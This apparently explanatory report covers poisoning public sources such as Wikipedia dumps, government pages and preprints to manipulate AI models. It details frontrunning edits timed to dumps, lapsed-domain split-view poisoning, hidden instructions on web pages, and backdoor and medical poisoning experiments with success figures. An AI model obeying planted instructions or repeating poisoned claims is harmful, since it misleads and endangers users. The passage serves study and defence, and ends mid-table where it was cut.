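# Poisoning authoritative public sources to manipulate AI systems

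## How AI systems come to trust public sources, and how attackers write to them

Poisoning an authoritative public source means placing false statements or hidden commands in a source that people, search engines or software builders treat as reliable, so that an AI system will repeat the statements or carry out the commands. The source might be a Wikipedia article, a page on a government or university website, a scientific preprint, a court record or a software manual. The attacker usually has no access to the AI system. They put text on the public web, and the system's builders or the search engine behind it then supply that text to the system.

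Researchers class the manipulation of AI systems through public sources as a kind of data poisoning, which means placing harmful material in the data a model trains on or retrieves in order to change its output. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in public text at three points and relies on it in a different way at each. Developers train the model on a large collection of documents. Later, a search may fetch passages to help it answer a question. When the model works as an agent, it may also open web pages in the middle of a task and act on what it finds.

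### Training

A model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a corpus, a body of documents that can run to trillions of tokens. Nobody can read that much, so builders mostly decide source by source what to include, what to filter, and how often to repeat what they keep.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) documents these decisions in full for a corpus of openly licensed text. Over a training run of one trillion tokens, the team repeats the text of Wikipedia and its sister sites six times, enough to make up 8.6% of the training data. It also repeats papers from the preprint server arXiv and US agency documents from Regulations.gov six times. The team assumed that the smaller sources in the corpus were high quality. It runs its quality classifier only on ordinary web pages, and it doesn't filter Wikipedia, arXiv or Regulations.gov for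 toxicity. A false sentence in a Wikipedia article therefore goes through fewer checks than the same sentence on a blog.

Official sources do not automatically get this treatment. The same mixture cuts US patents and documents from the Government Publishing Office to a quarter of their natural weight. The team had trained small test models on each of the larger sources and favoured the sources whose models scored well on benchmarks. Those scores measure how useful a source is for training and are little evidence of whether its content is true.

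*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of its open model, puts Wikipedia and Wikibooks at 0.04% of the main training mix, about a two-hundredth of their share in the Common Pile mixture. Academic PDFs make up 13.6%, from a crawl that started at academic sites and paper repositories. Web pages make up 76.1%, and the institute scores them for quality with a classifier trained to treat chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of good text. The classifier favors prose that reads like a good answer, whether or not it is true. When the web crawl holds several near-identical copies of a page, the institute keeps the newest, so a version that someone altered later could replace the clean original.

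One bad article within that 0.04% is probably too little to affect the model's general behaviour. But it may make up most of the training data on an obscure medicine or a village council.

Builders also tend to finish training on trusted or recent text. Kandpal and colleagues raise the Wikimedia share to 15.3% for the last part of training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes giving academic text a larger share than it had in the published recipe the model started from. *ufakzeka-1* (September 2026), a paper on a small Turkish model, reports adding the August 2026 dump of Turkish Wikipedia in the last stage of training. (A dump, or snapshot, is a frozen copy of a changing source, distributed for reuse.) An edit to a public page can therefore get into a finished model within weeks, and an attacker who knows when the source will be copied can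 time the edit to be included.

### Retrieval and the reassuring citation

A model's knowledge from training goes out of date, so many systems look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a component called the retriever selects passages relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input.

In a closed system, such as a hospital's, the builder decides which sources to trust just once, when choosing the corpus. A typical retriever then converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that roughly capture meaning, and returns the passages nearest to the question. Nearness reflects topic, so a false passage about a drug's dose can be as near to the question as the true one.

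On the open web, a search engine chooses the sources. Google tells website owners that its AI features rely on its core search ranking and quality systems, and Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes those systems as "fundamentally designed to surface reliable and relevant information". A page that ranks well in ordinary search is therefore more likely to appear in the AI answer too.

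Two studies found that AI systems cite Wikipedia more than any other site. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations. Government sites received a third of that share, or about 8% of all citations. This figure includes PubMed Central, a US government archive of biomedical papers, but leaves out any government site outside the top 25. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports a similar 7–9% for government and institutional sources. In that study, OpenAI's search cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries, and Google's AI Overviews cited it for 28%.

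The pattern does not hold everywhere. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) finds that government institutions receive 4.5% of citations, while news media, industry portals and social media or independent creators together receive about 69%. An attacker targeting those engines would have less reason to use a ministry's website.

The answer then reaches a person, usually with links that make it more persuasive. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 US participants. Reference links raised trust in AI answers, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran an experiment in which 303 people asked their own questions. Citations again raised trust, even when chosen at random, but participants rated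 answers with random citations below answers with relevant ones. People may be better at spotting a bad link when the question is their own.

Participants in the Ding experiment checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they very rarely clicked the sources in Google's AI summaries. The Decoder reported the figure as 1 percent of users (*Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*).

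Clicking the link to a poisoned source may not help a reader catch the false statement. The link works, the page belongs to the institution it appears to belong to, and the statement is there, so readers who check carefully end up more convinced than those who don't.

### Agents that browse and act

An agent is a model that can use tools, so it may send email, fill in forms, run code or make purchases as well as write text. Some agents only read and report, such as a deep-research agent, which runs many searches on one question and writes a report with citations. Others act on what they read, so the text of a web page can lead them to take an action.

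One common precaution is an allowlist, a list of sources that the system accepts without further checks. An organisation might, for example, let its agent open pages only on government domains. This keeps out a lot of unreliable material, but the agent checks only the address, not the text, so anyone who can add text to a listed site can get the agent to accept it.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described the attack that makes this dangerous and named it indirect prompt injection. In this attack, a model follows commands that it finds in material it was only asked to read. Greshake and colleagues showed that a third party could attack a model remotely by leaving commands where a search was likely to pick them up. Researchers already knew that users could get a chatbot to break its rules, but they had assumed that the attacker was the person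 typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and found that text on a web page could steer Bing's sidebar assistant even when the text was invisible to human visitors.

They explained that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. Conventional software usually keeps the two apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of words. They therefore compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program. The demonstrations were examples and do not show how often such an attack works. The lasting contributions were the description of the problem and an overview of its possible consequences, from data theft and fraud to commands that copy themselves from one mailbox to the next.

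### Five routes into an authoritative source

Some attackers put a file on the official site itself, either by breaking in or by using an upload form that the institution left open. The file then has a government or university address. Scammers have put fake support numbers on official sites this way.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) stresses that an attacker needs only the ordinary functions of a platform, since anyone can edit a wiki or comment on a Reddit thread. The obstacle is other people, who can undo the attacker's changes. Wikipedia editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, according to earlier research cited in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). A plausible wrong date in a rarely visited article could well last longer than an obscenity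 in a popular one.

A third route is to submit through the normal channel, as any author, litigant or developer would. Preprint servers, courts and software registries accept material from outsiders, and many check its form more closely than its accuracy. The Common Pile collects the abstract of every arXiv paper, and its filters keep 98.7% of them, so nearly all the screening of those abstracts happens at arXiv. Dataset builders can narrow this route by leaving out some of what outsiders submit. The Common Pile takes documents that agencies publish on Regulations.gov but not public comments, and its Caselaw Access Project collection consists of judges' decisions and opinions. A hidden instruction in a party's court filing would not enter that collection, though it could still reach an AI assistant that a clerk or lawyer uses to read the case file.

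Attackers can also exploit a trusted site's reputation by imitating the site or buying its old address. Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the address, along with any links and list entries that still point to it. Carlini and colleagues measured this risk in ten image collections that distribute web addresses and leave each user to download the pictures. For 1,000 dollars, a buyer could have taken over lapsed domains holding between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each collection. For 60 dollars, they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large collections, a share that earlier work had found sufficient for some attacks. These figures are for images. An allowlist that still names a lapsed domain has the same weakness, but a text corpus distributed as a finished copy does not.

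The last route is for attackers to publish the falsehood on their own website. A government, company or institute needs nobody's permission to do this, but it does need an established reputation, which takes time and money to build. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention a commercial version already in use, in which brands publish AI-written "best of" lists that rank themselves first. A state that owns news outlets can work on a larger scale.

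### Planted claims and planted instructions

Whatever route it takes, the attacker's text can be a planted claim, which is a false or slanted statement for the model to repeat as fact, or a planted instruction, which tells the model what to do. Suppose an attacker wants a town's residents to hire a firm called Brightway. They could plant a claim on the town council's web page about collecting old furniture by adding the false sentence "Since May, Brightway has handled all collections for the council." Or they could plant an instruction by adding a line, invisible to human visitors, that orders any AI system reading the page to recommend Brightway. A resident who asks a chatbot about an old sofa may get the same answer either way.

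To defend against planted instructions, builders can train a model to treat fetched text as information and never as orders, scan pages for text addressed to AI systems, or require a person's approval before an agent acts. These defences do not stop a planted false statement, at least where the system only answers questions, because the statement is on topic and contains no orders, and the model is meant to report what it retrieves.

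A system can check the claim against other sources, such as the council's published contracts. This may miss the instruction, which contains no factual claim for another page to contradict, and an agent may have obeyed it before the check starts. Checking provenance, the record of who wrote a text and whether it has changed, is more likely to catch both if the record shows that a stranger altered the page.

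Some text falls between a statement and an instruction. "The booking form has moved to this address" is worded as a statement, but an agent with a form to fill in will treat it as an instruction. Training blurs the difference further, because a model in training learns from commands as it learns from any other text, without carrying them out. The worry at this stage is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

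### The chain that every attack must complete

To succeed, an attack has to get through four steps. The attacker writes the text into the source. The text survives review there long enough for a crawler or search engine to copy it. A training pipeline collects it, or a retriever selects it. Finally, the model believes or obeys it. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of the whole is their product:

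P(success) = P(written) × P(survives) × P(collected or retrieved) × P(believed or obeyed)

Suppose the Brightway attacker has a 50% chance of getting the sentence onto the council's page and a 40% chance that it stays up until the search engine's next visit. The retriever picks that page for 30% of residents' questions about old furniture, and the model repeats the claim 60% of the time when given the page. The chance that the model repeats the claim in answer to any one question is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

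The first two steps happen once, while the last two happen again with every question. If 1,000 residents ask, the expected number of wrong answers is 36, but the actual number is unlikely to be 36. There is an 80% chance that the attack fails at the first two steps and nobody gets a wrong answer, and a 20% chance that it gets through and about 180 people do. The attacker can also try more than one council. If they make ten attempts at the same odds, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one page stays poisoned is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A council that notices and warns the others would lower that chance.

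Few studies of these attacks measure every step from planting the content to changing the AI's output. Carlini and colleagues observe that a large literature assumes the attacker can alter the training data, and they examined whether anyone could. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that studies of RAG poisoning generally assume write access, while studies of how to get content into AI answers largely assume that the content will be retrieved. In their own experiments, they measure separately how often the poisoned page reaches the agent and how often the agent's report then mentions what the attacker is promoting, and multiply the two rates.

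An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended output. If the poisoned text is already in the model's input when a trial begins, the rate measures only the last step of the attack. If a laboratory result of 90% replaces the 60% above, the Brightway attack still succeeds on only 5.4% of questions.

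## Malicious edits timed for Wikipedia's database dumps

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a reader is unlikely to see it. Quick reversion protects training data much less. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and offers dumps instead, which keep each article as it stood when the copying software reached it. If an article contained a false sentence at that moment, the sentence stays in the dump permanently, and anyone who trains on that dump gets it, even if an editor removed it from the live site two minutes later.

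Carlini and colleagues described an attack they named frontrunning poisoning, in which the attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before the dump software copies it. The edit only has to last until the article is copied, so the attacker needs to know when that will happen.

### Predicting the copying time

At the time of the study, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The dump software sorted the articles by ID number, split the list into blocks, and gave each block to a separate program that copied its articles in ascending ID order. The whole job took nearly a day, so an attacker who knew only the date could be off by many hours about when a given article would be copied.

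But the pace hardly changed from one dump to the next, and Wikimedia published live progress reports that showed when each dump began. If the software reached an article nine hours into the previous dump, it would reach it about nine hours into the next one:

predicted copying time = start of this dump + (copying time in the last dump − start of the last dump)

The dumps don't list when each article was copied, so the team reconstructed the times from the edit histories. Wikipedia records the exact time of every edit, and the software must have copied an article after the last edit that the dump contains and before the first edit that it lacks. For a rarely edited article, those two edits may be days apart, but the software copies articles in ID order, so edits to articles with nearby IDs narrow the range. If the dump contains an edit made to article 5,000 at 14:10 and lacks one made to article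 5,002 at 14:40, the software must have copied article 5,001 between those two times.

The team then fitted a straight line to these intervals for each program. For the previous dump, the line was off by at most 27 minutes on average. Most forecasts for the next dump fell within 30 minutes of the time the team later reconstructed. Adding the two errors, they concluded that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within about an hour of the true copying time.

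### Two ways to miss the dump

An hour's error matters only if editors usually revert edits in less than an hour. The team searched all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 for reversions, which they identified by phrases common in their edit comments. They then measured the time between each reversion and the edit immediately before it. Half of the reversions came within about five minutes, but about 32% took more than an hour.

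These figures probably overstate how quickly editors revert vandalism. When the vandalism was older than the last edit, the method counted too short a time. It also included only edits that somebody reverted, so the data omit plausible falsehoods that nobody noticed.

A timed edit can fail because it comes too late, after the software has copied the article. It can also fail because it comes too early and an editor reverts it before the copying. Making the edit earlier makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely. The team therefore tried shifting all the edits by the same amount, a, relative to the predicted times, and calculated a lower bound on the share that would get into the dump:

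A(a) = average over all articles of [1 if the edit is in time, otherwise 0] × [1 − chance that editors revert it before copying]

The researchers knew only the interval in which each article was copied, and they assumed the worst case for the attacker at both ends of it. If the software copied an article at some point between 9:00 and 10:00, an edit at 9:10 counts as too late, although the copying may have happened at 9:45. An edit at 9:00 counts as in time, but it has to last until 10:00, and only about 32% of edits last that long.

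With the best shift, the bound came to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Carlini and colleagues calculated this from past edits and dumps and made no edits themselves, because they thought testing the attack on a live encyclopedia would be unethical. They acknowledged that limits on how fast an account can edit, and bans on the addresses vandals use, would probably stop anyone from reaching 6.5%. They also chose the best shift with hindsight. But they allowed the attacker only one try per article, and a persistent attacker could put the sentence back after each reversion.

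Few attackers would want to edit millions of articles. For an attacker with only a handful of targets, 6.5% is more useful as the minimum chance that a single edit to an average article gets into the dump. If that attacker edits ten articles once each, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one false statement gets in is at least 1 − 0.935¹⁰, or about 49%. Rate limits would hardly affect someone making only ten edits.

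The team also pointed out that 6.5% is far more than earlier poisoning attacks had needed. Some had worked with 0.001% of the training data. However, 6.5% of Wikipedia is a much smaller share of a modern training set. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of Olmo 3's main training mix, so even if every word of the poisoned articles were false, they would account for only 0.0026% of the mix. An attacker who adds one sentence per article would control much less, though that may still be enough on an obscure subject.

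### Smaller Wikipedias

The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset often used to train multilingual models. The lower bounds ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. One reason is that the software copies a small Wikipedia quickly, which makes it easier to predict when it will reach an article. A small Wikipedia also changes less between dumps, so the copying speed is steadier.

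Some of the lowest figures may reflect the method more than actual safety. Languages with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, have wide intervals around the copying times, and assuming the worst at both ends of a wide interval gives a very small bound. The warning about bans and rate limits also applies here.

Models for small languages tend to depend more on Wikipedia because there is less other text to train on. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. A poisoned article in a small language therefore makes up a larger share of the training text, and it is also more likely to get into a dump.

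### Expired domains and the cost of hashes

Frontrunning works on dumps because they are finished copies made at a known time. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so an attacker can instead buy a lapsed domain that is still on the list. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it get different pictures from the same address. Controlling 0.01% of a dataset often cost no more than $60 a year, and the attacker doesn't need to time anything because they control the domain for as long as they pay for it.

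The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the list, so the team tested whether replacing pictures alone was enough. In their own copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, they replaced 1,000 pictures hosted on domains that were for sale. In 60% of trials, a model trained on that copy gave a particular image the attacker's chosen label.

People were still downloading the datasets. The team bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then checked whether somebody had already done this by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one in a smaller dataset, CC3M, but its new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in a sample of a few thousand domains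 from LAION-400M. This is decent evidence that nobody had attacked those two datasets on a large scale by 2022, though a careful attacker with a few domains could have escaped the search.

Cryptographic hashes can stop this attack. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel changes the code. Whoever compiles the list publishes a hash for every picture, and the user's software recalculates the hash after downloading and discards any picture whose hash doesn't match.

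Pictures on the web also change for innocent reasons, such as when a site resizes or recompresses them. CC3M had 3.3 million pictures in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched the original files. Requiring an exact match would therefore discard 1.8 million available pictures, or 62%, to keep out a few malicious ones. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep most of them, but attackers know how to alter a picture so that it passes such a check.

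The maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes after the team contacted them, and the team added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Publishing hashes is not enough if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the available download scripts didn't check them.

Hashes do nothing against frontrunning. By the time Wikimedia can calculate a hash for a dump, the false sentence is already in the file.

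### Random order and a one-day hold

For dumps, the team proposed making the attacker's edit last longer. One way is to copy the articles in random order over a full day, so that nobody can predict when an article's turn will come. The team put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. An edit that lasts 2.5 hours has a 2.5/24 chance of being on the page when the software arrives, so the share of articles protected is

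1 − 2.5/24 = 1 − 0.104 = 0.896

or about 90% (the paper gives 89.5%). The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't use extra accounts to put the edit back after the first reversion.

The true share is probably a little lower, judging by the team's own data. About 10% of the reversions came more than a day after the edit. If an attacker makes an edit that lasts that long as the dump begins, the dump will include it whatever the order. Another 22% of the reversions came between an hour and a day after the edit, and the dump would include some of those edits too. Protection therefore can't exceed about 89%.

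Random order would let through about 10% of malicious edits. That estimate of what would actually happen is not directly comparable to the 6.5% of articles the original attack was said to reach, which is a deliberately pessimistic minimum for the attacker. A fairer baseline is the 32% of edits that last more than an hour, since an hour is about the attacker's timing error. Against that baseline, random order cuts the attacker's chances by roughly two thirds.

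The team considered a holding period more thorough. Wikimedia would copy each article, wait a day, apply any reversions that trusted editors had made in the meantime, and then release the dump. It would have to ignore changes from everyone else, or attackers could use the wait to delete good text. In the English data, editors had made 50% of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day hold would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the dump as a five-minute hold. The delay would matter little for a file released once or twice a month.

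Outside English Wikipedia, a much smaller share of reversions may happen within a day. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) counted about 467 million reverted edits across all of the foundation's wikis and found that 55% were undone within 48 hours and 62% within a week. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 90% because they include every case in which a page returned exactly to an earlier version. On many of the foundation's small dictionaries, more than 95% of reversions came in a later month than the edit, which doesn't look like ordinary vandalism. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that 90% holds everywhere.

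Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the edit. An attacker can make that less likely by choosing an article few people watch or a language edition with few moderators, or by writing something that looks correct to a human reader.

### What Wikimedia has changed since

The team told Wikimedia's researchers about the problem before publishing, and they acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its dump system for other reasons. On 12 January 2026, it decided to publish files from a new export system and drop the mid-month dumps, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public tracker where its engineers plan their work. Wikimedia told users it was making the change because the new files are more stable. The plan doesn't include random order or a holding period.

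Monthly dumps give an attacker 12 chances a year instead of 24, but each poisoned dump stays the latest one for longer, so more people may download it.

The new system exports articles from a table of every page's current version, rather than copying them one by one from the live site as before. Another Phabricator task, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, explains that Wikimedia updates this table daily. New edits reach Wikimedia's data store after about an hour, and the design in *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* adds daily and monthly checks for missing edits. *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* schedules the exports to start on the 1st of each month.

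The new system removes the step-by-step order that the attack relied on, but it doesn't make the timing unpredictable. An attacker would now want to know when the table takes in its last edits before an export. If that happens at a regular hour, one good estimate would work for every article, which could make the new system easier to attack than the old one, though no one seems to have tested this.

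The old system is still in use. Wikimedia has deprecated its files of complete page histories, but its engineers have no plans to move pages-articles, the file containing the current text of articles without their discussion pages, off it. This file is the obvious choice for training on encyclopedia text, and the original timing analysis may still apply to it.

The new exports come with standard cryptographic hashes (SHA-256), which Wikimedia's engineers added under *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. Users can check these to confirm that a file hasn't changed since Wikimedia produced it, but the hashes don't show whether an article was accurate when the system copied it.

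Developers can filter edits themselves using the complete page histories, without waiting for Wikimedia. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how editors work, is built from the April 2026 history of French Wikipedia and leaves out edits that someone later reverted. It finds them by checking whether a page has returned exactly to one of its previous 15 versions. This filter would miss a frontrunning edit, since the reversion comes after the dump. But a developer could take each article's latest version that stood for at least a day, which would amount to a one-day hold, though the text of busy articles would be slightly older.

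In April 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, added revert-risk scores to its data from Wikidata, the foundation's database of structured facts. The scores estimate how likely an edit is to be reverted. A customer could use them to hold back a suspicious edit before any human has looked at it.

### The 2025 government guidance

Official security advice covers both attacks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, which is not binding.

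The agencies describe split-view and frontrunning poisoning, take their figures from the 2023 research, and tell anyone who uses web-scale data to treat both attacks as viable threats. They write that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", but the research gave that figure as a minimum, and the agencies leave out the effect of bans and rate limits. They also say that Wikipedia makes its dumps twice a month, which has been out of date since January 2026.

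"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" recommends defending against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each file and discarding any download that doesn't match. It also recommends that dataset compilers periodically download the material again and review anything that has changed. This could keep some of the images that a strict hash check would discard, but someone would have to review 1.8 million of them for CC3M alone.

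The agencies repeat the advice to counter frontrunning by randomising the order of copying or holding the text for review, and they acknowledge that neither will stop an edit that looks valid to a human. They also tell users to accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified, but they don't name such a party, and Wikimedia's hashes don't provide that kind of verification.

Much of their general advice would not help detect a frontrunning edit. They recommend using authoritative sources where possible, signing data when it arrives, and recording where it came from. A poisoned Wikipedia dump would pass all of these checks because it is a genuine Wikimedia file that nobody has altered since its release. To be useful, the provenance record would have to cover each edit, including who made it and how long it stood.

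The agencies also suggest that buyers ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their systems are free of known compromised data. A supplier could truthfully certify this about a model trained on a poisoned dump if nobody had noticed the edit.

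## False medical claims in training text and preprints

A false statement in a training corpus may have no effect, because the corpus may also hold thousands of true statements on the same subject. To learn how much false text it takes to change a model, researchers have to poison a corpus themselves and train on it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of a training corpus with invented medical articles. A model became more likely to produce harmful medical text when as little as 0.001% of its training tokens came from those articles.

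### The parts of the corpus that outsiders can change

Alber and colleagues worked with The Pile, a widely used public corpus that combines 22 datasets. They classed seven of these as vulnerable, meaning that if someone collected them again today, members of the public could add text that nobody would properly review. The seven include Common Crawl (a huge copy of ordinary web pages), code from GitHub, questions and answers from StackExchange, and subtitles from YouTube. They classed the other 15 as stable, including two sets of biomedical papers and abstracts from PubMed, the US government's index of medical research.

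Most of The Pile's mentions of the medical terms the team looked for come from the PubMed sets, and much of the rest come from Common Crawl. AMPLYFI, a market-intelligence company that summarised the study, puts the vulnerable datasets' share of these mentions at 27.4%.

The share open to tampering is probably higher, because the team classified authoritative sources generously. It counted Wikipedia as stable because of the site's reputation for moderation, while acknowledging the risk from timed edits and unnoticed vandalism. It also counted arXiv as stable, although a well-written false paper would pass the moderators' checks, which the team describes as screening for offensive language, unscientific content and plagiarism.

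### Training on invented articles

The team used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to write 50,000 articles that read like medical research but contradicted accepted practice. The articles averaged 600 tokens each and together cost less than $100. The team mixed them directly into the training text instead of putting them on the web, so the experiment tests only the last step of an attack, whether the model absorbs the claim. NYU Langone, the lead researchers' hospital, explains that an attacker could carry out the earlier steps by hiding such an article in a web page's invisible code for a crawler to collect.

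The team trained its own models, which were much smaller than popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. NYU Langone also writes, incorrectly, that the team injected misinformation into those popular models. The team began with seven models of 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was clean, and in the other six the fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the text. Even 0.5% is a very large dose, at 157 million tokens. All 50,000 articles contain only about 30 million, so each article must have appeared several times in the training text.

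The more realistic test used 4-billion-parameter models trained on 104.7 billion tokens. Just 0.001% of those tokens is about 1.05 million, or some 1,750 articles of average length. Those articles would cost less than $4 at the price the team paid.

To measure harm, the team gave the models the beginnings of sentences, each built from a medical term and a word such as "symptoms", "risks" or "treatment". People read hundreds of the continuations and judged whether they could harm a patient. The lowest dose that made harmful continuations significantly more common was 0.001%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, gives the increase as 4.8%. The prompts were ordinary phrases that a patient might type into a search box, although the review describes them as adversarial. This makes the result more worrying, because the harm didn't depend on trick questions. Someone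 trying out the model for an afternoon would also be unlikely to notice such a small increase.

### Why medical exams missed the poison

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on seven standard benchmarks, two for general language and five for medicine. The benchmarks were mostly exam questions with a fixed set of answers. For each question, the team calculated the probability the model assigned to each option, averaged it over every order of the options, and took the option with the highest average as the model's answer.

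A test like this covers all of medicine, but the fake articles dealt with only about ten terms in each field. Few of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, one of the exams, would touch a poisoned term. Even on those questions, the model only has to rank the right option above the wrong ones, without writing the advice that would cause harm. Another test, PubMedQA, also supplies a research abstract to answer from.

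Models this small probably also score little better than guessing on medical exams, so poisoning could hardly lower their scores. But medical benchmarks can also miss poisoning in stronger models. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), researchers further trained OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o on poisoned medical data, and its benchmark scores stayed about the same. A hospital that chooses a model by its exam results therefore learns little about whether someone has tampered with it.

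### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Since exams didn't reveal the poison, the team tried checking each answer as the model produced it. They compared the answers with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". The check has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the answer and extracts its medical claims as triplets.
2. A smaller model matches each term to the closest one in the graph, so that "lung cancer" finds "lung carcinoma".
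3. The software looks for the whole triplet in the graph and flags the claim as potentially harmful if it isn't there.

An extra rule reverses the software's result for negative statements. The software would flag the claim that aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke, because the graph has no entry for that treatment. It therefore accepts the claim that aspirin does *not* treat haemorrhagic stroke.

The graph held 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 triplets. Alber and colleagues report that the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% really were harmful. These figures look good, but the test contained far more harmful text than a hospital would ever see. The team also reports that 78.1% of all verdicts were correct, and from the three figures one can work out the share of harmful passages, h. The wrong verdicts are the missed harmful passages plus the false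 alarms:

0.219 = 0.081h + 0.919h × (0.197 ÷ 0.803)

This gives h = 0.71, so about 715 of 1,000 test passages were harmful. The check flagged 657 of them, but it also flagged 161 (56%) of the 285 harmless passages.

Suppose 5% of the answers from a hospital's model contained harmful text and the check performed as it did in the test. Out of 1,000 answers, the check would catch 46 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 540 others. Only about 8% of the flagged answers would be harmful, so staff would soon stop reading the warnings.

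Most of the errors seem to come from turning prose into triplets, or from true facts missing from the graph. The lookup was right 99.4% of the time when tested on triplets taken from the graph itself and scrambled versions of them. A more complete graph and better extraction could therefore reduce false alarms considerably.

The check relies on a graph compiled automatically from papers and abstracts in PubMed, another authoritative source, so a false claim in enough of those papers could become one of the facts that the software checks against.

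### A percentage or a number of documents

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review written for health systems, cites the 0.001% result as evidence that the clinical danger is not theoretical. How worrying the result is depends on whether an attack requires a fixed percentage of false text or a fixed number of false articles. If it requires 0.001%, poisoning a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take about 167,000 articles. If it requires a fixed number, the 1,750 that were enough for the small model might also be enough for a large one. Writing 167,000 articles would cost only a few hundred dollars, but getting that many into a corpus unnoticed would be much harder than placing 1,750.

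Earlier research on poisoning pretraining, a model's main training run, had mostly measured the poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the Zhang of the Reddit study) showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data could plant backdoors. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, though developers normally train larger models on more.

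Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. Thirty-six of the models, including all those at the two largest sizes, were trained on the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or double the usual amount.

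Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input. To test this, the team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the output, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

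With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the training text was

share = (250 × 1,680) ÷ training tokens = 420,000 ÷ training tokens

The table compares this share with the number of documents an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the same text. The last row is an extrapolation because the team trained nothing that large.

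| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
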